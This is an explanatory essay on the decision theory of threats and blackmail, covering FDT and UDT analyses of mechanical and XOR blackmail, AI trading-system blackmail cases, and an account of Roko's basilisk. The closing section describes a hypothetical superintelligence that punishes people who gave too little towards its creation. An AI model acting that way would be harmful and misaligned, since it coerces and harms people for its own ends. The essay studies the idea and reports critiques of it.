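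One candidate baseline is what the threatener would have done if he had been unable to influence the target. In *Contrived Threats versus Uncontrived Warnings*, Elhauge (2016) uses this test to explain why courts condemn only some people who extract an agreement by threatening a lawful act. He argues that such a threat is unlawful only when it is contrived, meaning that the threatener would not have carried out the act if he had been unable to threaten it. The other candidate is what the target is entitled to. The philosopher Alan Wertheimer held that a proposal is a threat if it would leave someone who refuses it worse off than she ought to be, which often means violating her rights.

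The entitlement baseline does better with the slave owner but worse with a case from *Semi open thread blackmail*, in which a seller has contracted to supply a car but the contract doesn't specify the colour. Black paint costs £1 and green paint costs £150, which is more than the price of the car. The buyer much prefers black and didn't think it needed saying. The seller then commits to painting the car green unless he gets another £10. This looks like a threat even though the contract gives the buyer no right to a black car. The no-influence baseline explains why, since a seller with no hope of extracting £10 would never have used the green paint.

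The entitlement and no-influence baselines can disagree about whether an offer is a threat. Suppose a passer-by says he will pull a drowning child out for $1,000. On the entitlement baseline, this is a threat whoever says it, because anyone ought to save the child. On the no-influence baseline, as a commenter under *Unpacking the Concept of "Blackmail"* observed, it is a threat if he would have saved the child for free and a trade if he would have walked on.

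A lawful penalty can also be a threat on one baseline but not the other. An electricity company that cuts off customers who don't pay is making no threat on either, because it doesn't want to supply them for nothing and they have no right to free power. But jailing a thief costs the state money, and a state that did it purely to deter would stop if nobody could be deterred, so the penalty is a threat on the no-influence baseline. (To the extent that the state also wants thieves off the streets, it is giving a warning.) On Wertheimer's baseline, a fair sentence is not a threat, because a thief has no right to escape it. His baseline therefore makes it hard to describe law enforcement as justified coercion, which is how many people think of it.

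Threats are even harder to identify in the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to split $10, and the other accepts or refuses. If she refuses, neither gets anything. Suppose the responder announces that she will refuse any offer below $5. If the proposer offers $3, she will give up $3 to deprive him of $7. She would have taken the $3 if she couldn't influence him, so she is making a threat on the no-influence baseline. The proposer isn't, because he would have offered no more if he couldn't influence her answer. Yet she seems only to be insisting on a fair share. Her announcement may not count as a threat on the entitlement baseline, but that depends on first settling who is entitled to what. If the money belongs to nobody until both agree, her refusal takes nothing of his, but if it was his all along and the rules merely require her consent, she is threatening to deprive him of his own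 money.

The no-influence baseline is the more useful of the two for working out whether threats benefit the threatener. It picks out the harms that threateners plan only because they hope to influence the target. These are the harms a target might avoid by being known to refuse. The baseline's result for the slave owner is morally jarring, but it changes if he gives the regular beatings to keep his slaves obedient, because those beatings are then contrived as well.

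That correction matters more generally, because a threatener could exploit the baseline. If he altered himself to enjoy doing the harm, he would do it even to someone he couldn't influence, and his threat would look like an offer to refrain. The commenter who raised this possibility replied that the threatener would not have altered himself unless he had expected targets to respond. The baseline therefore has to apply to the threatener as he was before the alteration. Schelling had seen something similar in ordinary threats. A threatener who commits himself before he speaks has already changed his incentives, so he is in effect giving a warning.

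It isn't always clear how far back to go when choosing the default. *Extortion and trade negotiations* describes photographers who sell compromising pictures to the couples in them. Some may go where such couples meet for reasons other than making money from them, but photographers who work elsewhere go out of business, so only those who go to these places are left. In the Cuban missile crisis, the Americans took the default to be that Cuba had no nuclear missiles. The Soviets took it to be that a country could station missiles on an ally's territory, as the United States had done in Turkey.

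*Unpacking the Concept of "Blackmail"* raises a deeper doubt about using a default. A target who is already facing a threat knows that the default did not happen, so to use it she must reason about a situation she knows to be unreal. An FDT agent has the same problem when she considers outputs that her procedure does not give. The post suggests that "blackmail" may only be a name for cases in which people's intuitions tell them not to cooperate. If so, "don't give in to blackmail" gives little guidance about which demands to refuse. This is a fair complaint about borderline cases, but the running example is not one, since the target would have lost nothing on either baseline.

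### Why an ordinary threat is empty

Suppose the target in the running example has refused, and the threatener cares only about the money at stake and has no reputation to protect. Following through would lose him $5,000, and not following through would lose him nothing. A CDT threatener therefore doesn't follow through. Neither does an EDT threatener, because all he would learn from following through is that he was $5,000 poorer. A target who can foresee this refuses, and the threatener gains nothing. Ellsberg (1968), in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, a lecture first given in 1959, called this a built-in implausibility of threats.

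Game theorists express the point with two kinds of equilibrium. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, such that no player could do better by changing only their own. In the running example, "pay" and "follow through if she refuses" form a Nash equilibrium. The target would rather lose $1,000 than $10,000, and the threatener loses nothing by a threat he never has to carry out. But the equilibrium depends on him following through after a refusal, which he would not want to do if she did refuse.

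*Subgame Perfection* gives the standard example from business. A firm decides whether to enter a market, and if it enters, the incumbent either accommodates it or fights. In one Nash equilibrium, the newcomer stays out because the incumbent would fight. In the other, the newcomer enters and the incumbent accommodates it. The economist Reinhard Selten proposed in 1965 to keep only the second kind, which he called subgame perfect because the strategies form a Nash equilibrium in every part of the game that could be played on its own, including parts that play never reaches. Weisstein notes in *Subgame Perfect Equilibrium* that in a finite game where everyone sees every move, one can find such an equilibrium by working backwards from the last decision. In the running example, the last decision is whether to carry out the threat. The threatener would not carry it out, so the target refuses.

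A CDT threatener can make a threat credible by changing that last decision in advance. Ellsberg listed four techniques: a threatener can bind himself irrevocably, put up a forfeit that he loses if he backs down, make the victim unsure what would be rational for him, or appear irrational. Ellsberg thought Hitler had managed the last by actually being irrational. Schelling's examples include a driver who speeds up until he can't stop, so that the other car has to give way, and someone who hands the decision to an agent paid to carry out the threat. He also quotes a nineteenth-century account of the Bhats and Chárans, bards of western India who carried treasure through dangerous country. If robbers approached, a bard announced that he would wound himself, and if necessary kill himself or his child, and that the robbers would bear the disgrace. The bards were known never to hesitate, and the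 robbers generally gave way.

### A threatener who judges the whole policy

An updateless threatener doesn't need a forfeit or an agent to make his threat credible, because he settles his whole policy before he knows how the target will respond. If the target can predict him well, he has three policies to consider. If he makes no threat, he gets nothing. If he makes a threat but would let a refusal go, she foresees this and refuses, so he again gets nothing. If he makes a threat and would carry it out, she may pay. When this third policy has the highest expected utility, he follows it, which means doing the damage if she refuses.

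He therefore spends the $5,000 if she refuses. This has the same structure as counterfactual mugging, with the target's decision in place of the coin. He pays after a refusal for the sake of the case where she would have given in. An FDT threatener reaches the same result, because when he imagines his procedure outputting "let it go" after a refusal, he also imagines a target who predicted this and was more likely to refuse.

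Updateless reasoning therefore supports Nash equilibria that Selten's requirement rules out. The philosopher Gregory Kavka, writing about nuclear deterrence, asked whether it is rational to follow through on a threat or only to be disposed to do so.

An updateless threatener isn't tempted to back down, but he still needs the target to know that he is updateless. Claiming to be updateless proves little, because a CDT agent who could pass for updateless would gain the same payments without having to do the damage. The target needs some evidence about how the threatener reasons, such as a record of past behaviour or, for a computer program, its source code.

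### The break-even chance of refusal

Even a perfectly credible threat can fail. Schelling mentions several reasons. The threatener may have misjudged what the target wants, the message may not get through, or the target may already have committed herself to refusing. She may also be unable to comply. Let p be the probability that she refuses, for whatever reason, a threatener who would certainly follow through. The policy of threatening and following through is then worth

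(1 − p) × $1,000 − p × $5,000 = $1,000 − $6,000 × p.

This is positive only if p is below 1,000/6,000, or one in six. If one target in ten refuses, the threatener gains $400 on average, and a CDT threatener in the same position would pay up to $400 to bind himself in advance. If one in four refuses, he loses $500 on average and would do better not to threaten.

In general, with demand D and cost of following through C, a committed threat pays only if

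p < D / (D + C).

The harm does not appear in this formula, so a greater harm helps the threatener only if it makes the target less likely to refuse. The cost of carrying out the threat matters a great deal. The car seller asks for £10 and would spend an extra £149 on green paint, so his threat pays only if the chance of refusal is below 10/159, or about 6%. Preparing or delivering a threat may also cost something whether or not it succeeds. In the running example, a preparation cost of $400 would lower the break-even chance of refusal from one in six to one in ten.

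A threatener can raise his expected profit by threatening less. Schelling suggested attaching a threat to a lottery, so that a refusal brings only some probability of the harm. In the running example, a slightly more than 10% chance of losing $10,000 gives the target reason to pay $1,000. The threatener's expected cost after a refusal falls to about $500, and the threat is now profitable if p is below 1,000/1,500, or two in three. If one in four targets refuses, the full threat loses $500 on average, while the reduced one gains about $625.

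That calculation assumes the same people refuse either way. Schelling compared this to dividing burglars into those who steal for money, whom a modest risk of prison deters, and those who steal for fun, whom no available penalty would stop. If targets vary more smoothly, a smaller threat will also make fewer of them comply.

In every version, p depends on the target, unlike the odds of Omega's coin, and she can reason about how her policy affects the threatener. Whether she should adopt a policy of refusing is a separate calculation.

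### Threats without a message

Nozick and Schelling both assumed that the threatener communicates with the target. Nozick held that coercion requires one party to convey a claim to the other. Schelling pointed out that a racketeer can't sell protection to a customer who is never at home, and that a potential target may prevent a threat by making herself unreachable in time. An acausal threat has to work without any message, through the target's reasoning about the threatener.

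Suppose the threatener in the running example will not arrive until next year. He can't write ahead, but the target knows enough about him to work out that he will want $1,000 left for him in a certain place and will do $10,000 of damage if he finds nothing there. By the time he arrives, she has already chosen whether to leave the money. If she hasn't left it, a CDT threatener would have no reason to spend $5,000 punishing her. An updateless threatener might, if he thinks her reasoning last year depended on what his policy would be.

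For this to work without a message, all of the following must hold:

- The target must be able to work out that the threatener exists or will exist, what he demands, and what he will do if she refuses. If she can't identify the demand, she can't comply with it.
- The threatener must be able to find out or predict what she did, and he must be able to harm her or something she cares about.
- The harm must depend on her choice. With these payoffs, refusing has to raise her chance of suffering the damage by more than ten percentage points before paying $1,000 is worth it. If he would do the damage anyway, she should keep her money.
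- She must have good reason to believe that he would follow through, although he can't show her a forfeit or a signed contract.
- Her conclusion about him must depend on his actual policy, in the way that a good prediction depends on what it predicts. If she would have reached the same conclusion whatever his policy was, he gains nothing by following through.
- The chance that she refuses must be low enough for the policy to pay.

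The dependence in the fifth condition is subjunctive, since next year's threatener has no causal influence on this year's reasoning. The distinction MacDermott and colleagues drew between physical and logical causation therefore matters here. An updateless CDT threatener would follow through if the target had examined him and predicted his behaviour from what she found. He would not if she had only reasoned about what an agent like him would do, because his policy has no physical effect on her reasoning. An FDT threatener might follow through in both cases, as might an updateless EDT threatener who regarded his policy as good evidence of what she had concluded.

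A weak link makes the threat less profitable. The break-even formula assumes that a target never pays a threatener who would let a refusal go. A target who can't observe him may pay by mistake, out of fear of a threatener who would in fact do nothing. Let b be the probability that she pays such a threatener. He then gets $1,000 × b without ever following through, so a policy of following through has to earn more than that. The condition becomes

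p < (1 − b) × D / (D + C).

If half of all targets would pay out of mistaken fear, the threshold in the running example falls from one in six to one in twelve. If the target is equally likely to pay whatever the threatener's policy, then p = 1 − b. The condition can't hold in that case because D / (D + C) is less than 1, so the threatener does best never to follow through.

People who have never thought about the threatener are like Schelling's absent customer. The threatener's policy can't have influenced them, so punishing each of them would cost him $5,000 and gain him nothing. He would have a reason to punish someone only if she knew enough, and how much she would need to know depends on who he is and how well she can model him.

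## When refusing a threat is the best policy

In the running example, a threatener demands $1,000 and would spend $5,000 to do $10,000 of damage if the target refused. He loses money on average if more than one target in six refuses, so he has reason not to threaten anyone whose refusal he can foresee. A target with a policy of refusing may therefore never be threatened. But if he threatens her anyway, the policy costs her $10,000, when paying would have cost $1,000. Whether she should adopt it depends on how often he would threaten her despite the policy.

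### A blackmailer who must be sure of payment

In a case Yudkowsky and Soares call mechanical blackmail, a blackmailer has information that incriminates both himself and the agent, and its publication would cost each of them $1,000,000. He has written a program that, once started, will publish the information unless the agent pays him $1,000 within 24 hours. He can't stop the program once it is running, and it sends her a letter explaining all this. The blackmailer is a perfect predictor. He wants the $1,000 but not the scandal, so he starts the program if and only if he predicts that she would pay on receiving the letter.

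The program makes the threat credible because it leaves the blackmailer no decision to make after a refusal. Once the letter has arrived, a CDT agent reasons that the program is already running, so she will lose $1,000 if she pays and $1,000,000 if she doesn't. She pays, and an EDT agent pays for the same reason. The blackmailer can foresee this, so he can safely blackmail either of them. Both would have been better off if they were people who refuse, and before he made his prediction, each would have paid up to $1,000 to bind herself to refusing.

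An FDT agent reading the letter compares what happens under each of her procedure's possible outputs. If it outputs "pay", the blackmailer has predicted this and started the program, and she loses $1,000. If it outputs "refuse", he has predicted that too and left the program alone, and she loses nothing, so she refuses.

A perfect predictor never sends the FDT agent the letter, so she never has to act on her policy of refusing. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore also consider a blackmailer who has a 0.0009 chance of wrongly predicting that a refuser will pay. He never makes the opposite mistake, so an agent who pays always receives the letter and loses $1,000, while an agent who refuses loses 0.0009 × $1,000,000 = $900 on average. The FDT agent still refuses, even after the letter arrives and she knows that the blackmailer has misjudged her and that refusing will cost her $1,000,000. Schwarz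 calls FDT's advice about blackmail "insane", but he is objecting to the rationality of the act, not the value of the policy.

The break-even error rate is 0.1%. At 0.11%, refusing costs $1,100 on average, and the FDT agent pays. (Yudkowsky and Soares print the rate as 0.011%, which must be a misprint, since refusing would then cost only $110.) When refusing is the better policy, the FDT agent does not want to switch to CDT for the day the letter arrives. She reasons that if her procedure switched, the blackmailer would have foreseen it and would target her more often.

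### The termite letter

A letter can extract money from an EDT agent even if the sender threatens nothing. In another of Yudkowsky and Soares's cases, an agent has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. A predictor who is greedy but known to be honest finds out whether the rumour is true. He writes that he has sent her the letter if and only if exactly one of these statements is true:

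- She has no termites, and she will pay him $1,000 on receiving the letter.
- She has termites, and she will not pay him on receiving the letter.

The blackmailer's predictions are infallible. The case is called XOR blackmail, after the "exclusive or" in logic, which means that exactly one of two statements is true.

An EDT agent who receives the letter pays. Given the letter, paying means she has no termites and loses only $1,000, while refusing means she has termites and loses $1,000,000. Knowing herself well doesn't help her, because she would pay even if she already knew that she was going to. The predictor can therefore check which EDT agents in town have houses without termites, write to all of them and collect $1,000 from each.

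The mistake is easier to see from the two policies as they stand before any letter arrives.

| | Termites | No termites |
|---|---|---|
| Policy of paying | No letter, −$1,000,000 | Letter, −$1,000 |
| Policy of refusing | Letter, −$1,000,000 | No letter, $0 |

Let p be the probability, before any letter arrives, that there are termites. Termites cost the agent $1,000,000 × p on average, whether her policy is to pay or to refuse. Paying costs her an extra $1,000 × (1 − p) on average and doesn't make termites less likely. If p is 10%, the extra cost is $900.

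Paying wastes much more in the original version by Soares and Fallenstein. An AI system that trades shares assigns a 0.4% chance to a scandal that would cost it $150 million, and an AI researcher sends the corresponding letter asking for $100 million. If the system's policy is to refuse, it loses 0.004 × $150 million = $600,000 on average, all of it from the scandal. If its policy is to pay, it loses an additional 0.996 × $100 million = $99.6 million on average.

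CDT and FDT agents both refuse to pay the predictor, but for different reasons. Suppose each has termites, receives the letter and refuses, and is then asked what would have happened if she had paid. The CDT agent answers that the letter would still have come, the house would still have had termites, and she would have lost another $1,000. Her answer implies that an infallible predictor would have made a mistake. The FDT agent answers that the predictor would have foreseen the payment and never sent the letter, but that she would still have had termites, because they don't depend on her decision procedure.

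The letter isn't a threat in the sense used so far, because the predictor did not put the termites there and will do nothing to the agent if she refuses. In *termite dilemma*, Yudkowsky (signing as EY) objects to the word "blackmail" for this reason. He adds that an agent who refuses will see the letter only if she has termites, so for her it is a free and valuable warning.

Philosophers have used XOR blackmail mainly against EDT. David Lewis accused EDT of recommending that people manage the news, meaning that they choose acts for what they indicate rather than what they cause. In *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, Isaacs and Levinstein (2024) argue that Newcomb's problem doesn't establish this charge, since FDT also recommends taking one box, but not as a way of managing the news. They think XOR blackmail does support the charge, but they put more weight on their own case, which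 has no exotic predictor. In it, an EDT agent pays to rig a light that would otherwise tell him how likely he is to come to harm.

*Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics* argues instead that the fault lies in choosing only after taking the letter into account. The table supports this. Before the letter arrives, an agent's policy is no evidence about termites, so an EDT agent who could choose her policy then would choose to refuse. An updateless EDT agent sticks to that choice when the letter comes.

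### The virus and the stolen source code

Mechanical blackmail also has a forerunner, counterfactual blackmail, in Soares and Fallenstein's paper. A researcher has the source code of the AI trader and can predict it perfectly. He has written a virus that would crash the market and cost him and the trader at least $150 million each. Once released, the virus lies dormant for a day, and only a $100 million payment will stop it. The researcher is very risk-averse, so he will release it only if he is confident that the trader will pay.

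A CDT trader pays once the virus is out, because losing $100 million is better than losing $150 million. The researcher foresees this and releases the virus. An updateless CDT trader refuses, because the researcher will study its policy before he acts and won't release the virus if that policy is to refuse. An ordinary CDT trader could get the same protection by rewriting itself to refuse before the researcher took the code.

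In retro blackmail, the trader can rewrite itself before the researcher decides whether to release the virus, but he already holds a copy of its original code. He uses that copy to predict what the trader will do, including whether it will rewrite itself. If he could tell from the old code that the trader would rewrite itself to refuse, he would not release the virus.

A CDT trader turns down the chance to rewrite itself so that it cannot pay. It reasons that the researcher's prediction rests on the old copy of its code, which nothing it does now can affect. If he has predicted that it will rewrite itself, he won't release the virus, and the rewrite is unnecessary. If he has predicted that it won't, he will release the virus, and a trader that can no longer pay will lose $150 million instead of $100 million. The researcher works out this reasoning from the old code and releases the virus.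 Soares and Fallenstein calculate that if the trader were sure that the researcher's model of it would decline the rewrite, it would pay up to $49 million to avoid being rewritten.

A CDT agent that can rewrite itself will therefore adopt a rule that handles predictors who examine it after it does so, but it will keep losing to those whose information predates the rewrite. Making the agent updateless doesn't solve this, because its policy still has no physical effect on a copy made earlier. An agent that follows FDT treats its choice as also settling what the copy does, so it would accept the rewrite, since the researcher's model of it would accept too. Soares and Fallenstein conclude that programmers can't count on an AI system to correct a flawed decision theory by itself.

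### How accurate the threatener must be

FDT does not always recommend refusing blackmail or threats. Its recommendation depends on how well the threatener predicts and how much harm he can do. For example, an FDT agent pays the mechanical blackmailer if he errs 0.11% of the time. *Iran and FDT* nevertheless presents FDT as one of the strongest formal arguments for never giving in to blackmail or threats.

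Suppose a threatener predicts correctly with probability q, whichever policy the target follows. He threatens exactly when he predicts payment, and he always follows through after a refusal. Let D be the demand and H the harm.

- **Policy of paying.** With probability q he foresees that she would pay and threatens her, and she pays. The average cost is q × D.
- **Policy of refusing.** With probability 1 − q he wrongly expects her to pay and threatens her, and she suffers the harm. The average cost is (1 − q) × H.

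Refusing is better if (1 − q) × H is less than q × D, which means

q > H / (H + D).

In the running example, the threshold is 10,000/11,000, or about 0.91. The table shows what happens when the threatener is right 99% of the time, with the demand fixed at $1,000.

| Harm | Accuracy needed for refusal | Average cost of refusing | Average cost of paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 0.909 | $100 | $990 |
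| $1,000,000 | 0.999 | $10,000 | $990 |

With the same predictor, refusing is clearly better than paying when the harm is $10,000, but costs about ten times as much as paying when the harm is $1,000,000.

These thresholds are much higher than the one in Newcomb's problem. The predictor there needs to be right only slightly more than half the time, because a correct prediction is worth a million dollars to the agent who takes one box. When an agent refuses a threat, a correct prediction saves her only the $1,000 demand, while a mistaken one costs her $10,000 or more.

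*Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics* uses a predictor who is right only 60% of the time to illustrate how little accuracy FDT requires. Its blackmailer asks for $100 to keep an embarrassing secret. If errors are equally likely in both directions, refusing is the better policy only when exposure would cost the agent less than $150. The AI trader's losses are in the same ratio, $150 million to $100 million, so its threshold is exactly 60%. Most blackmailers threaten a larger loss relative to their demand, so the predictor would have to be more accurate for refusal to be the better policy.

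A bigger harm therefore gives the threatener an advantage that his break-even formula leaves out, because the size of the harm helps determine whether refusing is an FDT target's best policy. If his predictions are right 99% of the time and he demands $1,000, she refuses when the harm is below $99,000 and pays when it is above. So he does better to threaten $100,000 in harm than $10,000 if the larger threat costs him no more.

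The threatener may gain by predicting less accurately. With a harm of $10,000 and an accuracy of 90%, refusing costs the target $1,000 on average and paying costs her $900, so she pays, and he collects $900 on average. If his accuracy were 99%, she would refuse. He would then threaten her by mistake once in a hundred times, at a cost to himself of $5,000, and so lose $50 on average. A target who would refuse benefits from being easy to predict, because he threatens her by mistake less often.

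### Threateners who threaten regardless

Even perfect prediction doesn't protect a refuser from someone who ignores the prediction. Suppose that a share s of threateners threaten everyone and always follow through, while the rest predict perfectly and threaten only those who would pay. A target with a policy of paying receives a threat from whichever kind of threatener she meets, and loses D. A target with a policy of refusing receives one only from the share s, and loses s × H on average. Refusing is better only if

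s < D / H.

In the running example, refusing is the better policy only if s is below 10%. If 5% of threateners threaten regardless, refusing costs $500 on average and paying costs $1,000. If 20% do, refusing costs $2,000. In mechanical blackmail, the corresponding limit is $1,000 / $1,000,000, the 0.1% found earlier. The same calculation applies because a blackmailer who sometimes mistakes a refuser for a payer, but never the reverse, has the same effect as a small share of threateners who threaten regardless.

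Imperfect prediction and unconditional threats both weaken the case for refusing, and their effects add up. In the running example, refusing is better if fewer than 10% of threateners threaten unconditionally and the rest predict perfectly. If the rest are right only 99% of the time, that limit falls to about 9%.

A target who could tell the two kinds of threatener apart would do better than under either policy. She could pay those who threaten regardless, since refusing doesn't discourage them, and refuse the others. With s at 5%, this would cost her only $50 on average. A commenter under *Blackmail, continued* suggests that an ordinary American prosecutor threatens regardless, much like a short computer script. The prosecutor threatens several charges, settles for a reasonable conviction if the defendant pleads guilty, and otherwise seeks the harshest punishment available. If so, a defendant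 gains nothing by signalling that he never pleads guilty.

"Never give in" thus follows from the acausal decision theories only if threateners predict accurately enough for the size of the harm, few enough of them threaten regardless of what they predict, and following through leaves them worse off. A commenter under *how to give in to threats without incentivizing them* gives the example of a lender who says he will repossess a house unless the borrower pays the mortgage. The lender would rather have the house than nothing, so he is giving a warning in Schelling's sense, and a borrower who ignores it as a threat will lose her home.

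### Whether refusers would meet such threateners

Defenders of refusal reply that s isn't fixed. People who threaten regardless usually became that way, or were sent by someone else, because threats tend to work. *how to give in to threats without incentivizing them* compares such a threatener to a stone with "Threat" written on it. A stone doesn't respond to anything the target does, so giving in to it looks sensible. But if targets look only at the demand and treat the stone like any other threatener, people will have less reason to throw stones at them.

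In the discussion below the post, another participant asked about a driver who sees a boulder rolling towards her. She surely ought to swerve, even though the boulder is unresponsive. The post's defence is that she should swerve for a natural boulder, because nobody put it there to influence her and swerving won't bring more of them, but if someone set the boulder rolling because drivers tend to swerve, she shouldn't. On this view, the same test applies to a threatener who has made himself as unresponsive as a boulder, even if he never tried to predict this particular driver.

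If the reply is right, it changes the arithmetic. Suppose that 12% of threateners would threaten a population of payers regardless of any prediction, but that three-quarters of these adopted the habit only because they expected targets to pay. If we take all 12% as given, refusing costs $1,200 on average and paying costs $1,000. If a general policy of refusing would have kept the three-quarters from adopting the habit, only 3% remain, and refusing costs about $300.

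Refusal deters a threat only if the threatener can foresee how targets will respond. A threatener who acts from spite, or from a habit he acquired among people who give in, won't be deterred by a policy of refusal he never considered. A threatener could also reason as the defenders of refusal do, and resolve to make threats no matter what policy his targets have adopted. Much then depends on who commits first.

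The discussion under *Blackmail, continued* points out that updateless agents can escape blackmail even as a minority, provided that blackmailers can tell them from everyone else. But the other targets must also know that blackmailers can do this. Otherwise, when a blackmailer lets an updateless agent off, the others may conclude that he would let them off too, which would give him a reason to punish her as an example.

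A few refusers will not stop a threatener who can't perfectly tell them from people who pay. Suppose that some targets always refuse and the rest always pay, and that the threatener judges 99% of each group correctly. He threatens only those he expects to pay, and he loses money if more than one in six of them refuse. If half of all targets are refusers, only one in a hundred of the people he threatens will refuse. His threats remain profitable until about 95% of all targets are refusers. Until then, a refuser gains from being easy to recognise, but she can't rely on the threatener to give up altogether.

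### Refusing just often enough

*how to give in to threats without incentivizing them* recommends that a target give in at random, rather than always or never, with a probability just low enough that the threatener would have done better not to threaten. The post takes the idea from a story by Yudkowsky about the ultimatum game. If a proposer with $10 to divide offers $1 to a responder who thinks $5 is fair, she accepts with a probability slightly less than 5/9. He keeps $9 when she accepts, so he expects slightly less than $5 and would have done better to offer a fair split. She still gets her $1 in more than half of cases.

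In the running example, the threatener breaks even if the target refuses one time in six, so she needs to refuse only slightly more often than that. If he knows her policy and cares about his average gain, he will not threaten her. If he threatens her regardless, she loses about

5/6 × $1,000 + 1/6 × $10,000 = $2,500

on average, instead of the $10,000 she would lose by always refusing. This policy does better than always paying as long as fewer than 40% of threateners threaten regardless, whereas a policy of always refusing requires fewer than 10%.

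The gain is even greater in mechanical blackmail, where carrying out the threat costs the blackmailer $1,000,000. An agent who refuses slightly more than once in a thousand times makes his threat unprofitable. If he starts the program anyway, she loses about $2,000 on average, compared with $1,000,000 if she always refused.

How often the target should refuse depends on how much the threatener would lose by following through, and he must be able to predict how often she refuses as well as whether she ever does. The post advises a target who knows nothing about the threatener's payoffs not to give in, but she then suffers the full loss from refusing if he is one of those who threaten regardless. A target who knows of a distant threatener only through reasoning has to estimate his losses without ever having dealt with him. If her estimate is too high, she will refuse too rarely, and he will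 gain by threatening her.

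## Roko's argument about a future superintelligence

The best-known example of a threat from an agent that its target could know only through reasoning involves an AI that nobody has built. In July 2010, a LessWrong member writing as Roko suggested that a benevolent superintelligence might one day punish people who had known that humanity was in danger and had given less than they could to protect it. Roko offered this argument, which became famous as "Roko's basilisk", as a reason not to build that kind of AI, though people usually retell it as a reason to help build it.

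### What Roko posted

Roko was criticising Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal that a superintelligence should pursue humanity's coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). The system would work out what people would want if they knew more and had thought further, and act on those wishes where they agree. Programmers would not have to write down human values themselves, so they would have fewer chances to make a mistake that nobody could later correct. They would also avoid imposing their own values on everyone else. Yudkowsky's research organisation, the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), hoped to create an AI that preserved what humans value. In 2010 people around the institute were still discussing CEV as a way to do this.

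Roko was a prolific and respected member of the forum. He was also an intern at the institute, according to RationalWiki's *Roko's basilisk*, an article hostile to LessWrong. On 22 July he posted an essay about people who wanted to give the institute everything they could. Some felt guilty about neglecting their families, and some had partners who threatened to leave them over the money. The next day he posted "Solutions to the Altruist's burden: the Quantum Billionaire Trick", which raised a worse worry.

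The worry concerned existential risks, meaning dangers that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. If superintelligence arrived and all went well, Roko wrote, the resulting system "may have precommitted to punish all potential donors" who knew about these risks but gave less than their whole disposable income. The prospect of punishment would lead people to give more, which would make a good outcome likelier. People who now ignored the problem would enjoy the new world. For many of those working on it, perhaps the less generous half, it would be "a living hell". A donor could respond by giving more, but Roko thought that anyone who reasoned like this would be an even likelier target. He called the punishment unjust, but "the kind of unjust thing that is oh-so-very utilitarian". (A utilitarian judges acts by their effect on everyone's total welfare.)

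Roko offered two remedies. One was the trick in the title, which relies on the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics. On this view, every possible outcome happens in some branch of reality. A donor buys a lottery ticket and commits to giving away any winnings. In some branch she wins and gives away a fortune, and he thought this would count as meeting the system's demand. When a commenter asked whether he was really doing this, Roko answered "sure".

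The other remedy was to change the design. Roko wanted to replace CEV with a goal that ruled out using punishments to influence people who work on existential risk. When a commenter objected that threats of torture would bring a mob with pitchforks to the institute's gates rather than more donations, Roko replied, "Right, and I am on the side of the mob with pitchforks." On 24 July he asked for a public promise, "on behalf of CEV, to not apply negative incentives in this case".

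In *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko’s basilisk* (2015), Rob Bensinger traces the usual retelling to a confusion about logic. Roko argued that if people build this system, it will punish those who didn't give enough. Someone who accepts that conditional may conclude that she had better give, or that nobody should build the system. Roko drew the second conclusion, although his lottery scheme also gave individuals a cheap way to comply.

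His reason for publishing the argument is less clear. By his own reasoning, the system could threaten only people who had thought of it, so spreading the idea put more people at risk. In the discussion below Bensinger's post, one participant suggested that Roko may have accepted this risk in order to warn people about utilitarian AI, and remarked on the irony. Another replied that someone else would have found the argument anyway, so it was better to publish it while there was still time to change the design.

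### Alice, who has read Bob's code

A simpler case leaves out the argument's politics and theology. Alice lives now, and Bob is a computer program that will run after she has made the important choices of her life. She has his complete source code and is certain that he will run. According to the code, Bob will do things Alice likes if she has left him a large sum of money, and things she dislikes if she hasn't. Bob has never communicated with her, but she seems to have a reason to leave him the money.

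In the running example, Bob wants Alice to leave him $1,000. If she doesn't, he can spend $5,000 to do $10,000 of damage to something she cares about. His code contains either a rule to punish her for leaving nothing or a rule never to punish her. Alice either pays when she finds the punishing rule or never pays.

| | Alice pays if she finds the punishing rule | Alice never pays |
|---|---|---|
| Bob punishes | Bob +$1,000, Alice −$1,000 | Bob −$5,000, Alice −$10,000 |
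| Bob never punishes | $0 each | $0 each |

If Bob follows CDT, he won't spend $5,000 to punish a choice that Alice has already made. Alice can see this in his code, so she keeps her money. If he follows an acausal decision theory, he may reason that Alice has in effect been running a copy of him. His decision procedure determines what she found in his code, so a policy of punishing can earn him $1,000. UDT supports this reasoning most clearly. A TDT agent refuses to pay when Omega asks for $100 after the coin has landed heads, and a TDT agent who already knows that Alice left nothing is in much the same position.

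Alice's certainty that Bob will run also matters, since with these amounts she has reason to pay only if the chance is above 10%.

In Roko's argument, living people are in Alice's position. But nobody has the source code of a future superintelligence, knows that one will exist, or knows that it could reach them. The story about Alice assumes these things, so Roko's argument needs further premises to supply them.

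### The premises

The post was dense, and Roko developed the argument further in the comments. It can be set out like this:

1. A superintelligence that acts on humanity's extrapolated wishes will probably exist one day, and it will judge that it should have existed sooner. (Forecasting and ethics.)
2. It will carry out a punishment whenever a policy of punishing has the best expected results, even though the punishment comes too late to change anything. (Decision theory.)
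3. Some people now can model the system well enough for their choices to depend on what its policy really is. (A claim about human knowledge. Decision theory explains why the argument needs it.)
4. Enough of these people would respond to the prospect of punishment by giving more. (Psychology, and decision theory as it applies to the target.)
5. The system will be able to find out or predict what they did, and to harm them or copies of them whose fate matters to them. (Technology and the philosophy of personal identity.)
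6. It will have no better way to bring about its own earlier creation. (Ethics and practical strategy.)

If all six are true, the system will have a policy of punishing people who knew about existential risk and gave less than they could, which gives these people a reason to give more now. Roko added that people should therefore not build such a system.

The superintelligence would wish it had existed sooner because it is benevolent. Around 150,000 people die every day, and it might have saved them. If the threat of punishment brought its creation forward by a day, a strict utilitarian might weigh those lives against the suffering of a few hundred or a few thousand donors. LessWrong readers were familiar with this kind of calculation. Yudkowsky had argued on the site that it would be right to torture one person for fifty years if this kept specks of dust out of enough other people's eyes.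 But he denied that an AI following CEV would torture anyone for giving too little, because torture and blackmail are contrary to the human values it would be acting on.

Bob will run whether or not Alice pays, but Roko's system demands help with its own creation. If it could exist only with a particular donor's help, she could escape punishment by refusing. The first premise therefore has to mean that the system will probably exist even if she refuses, which is plausible for one donor among many.

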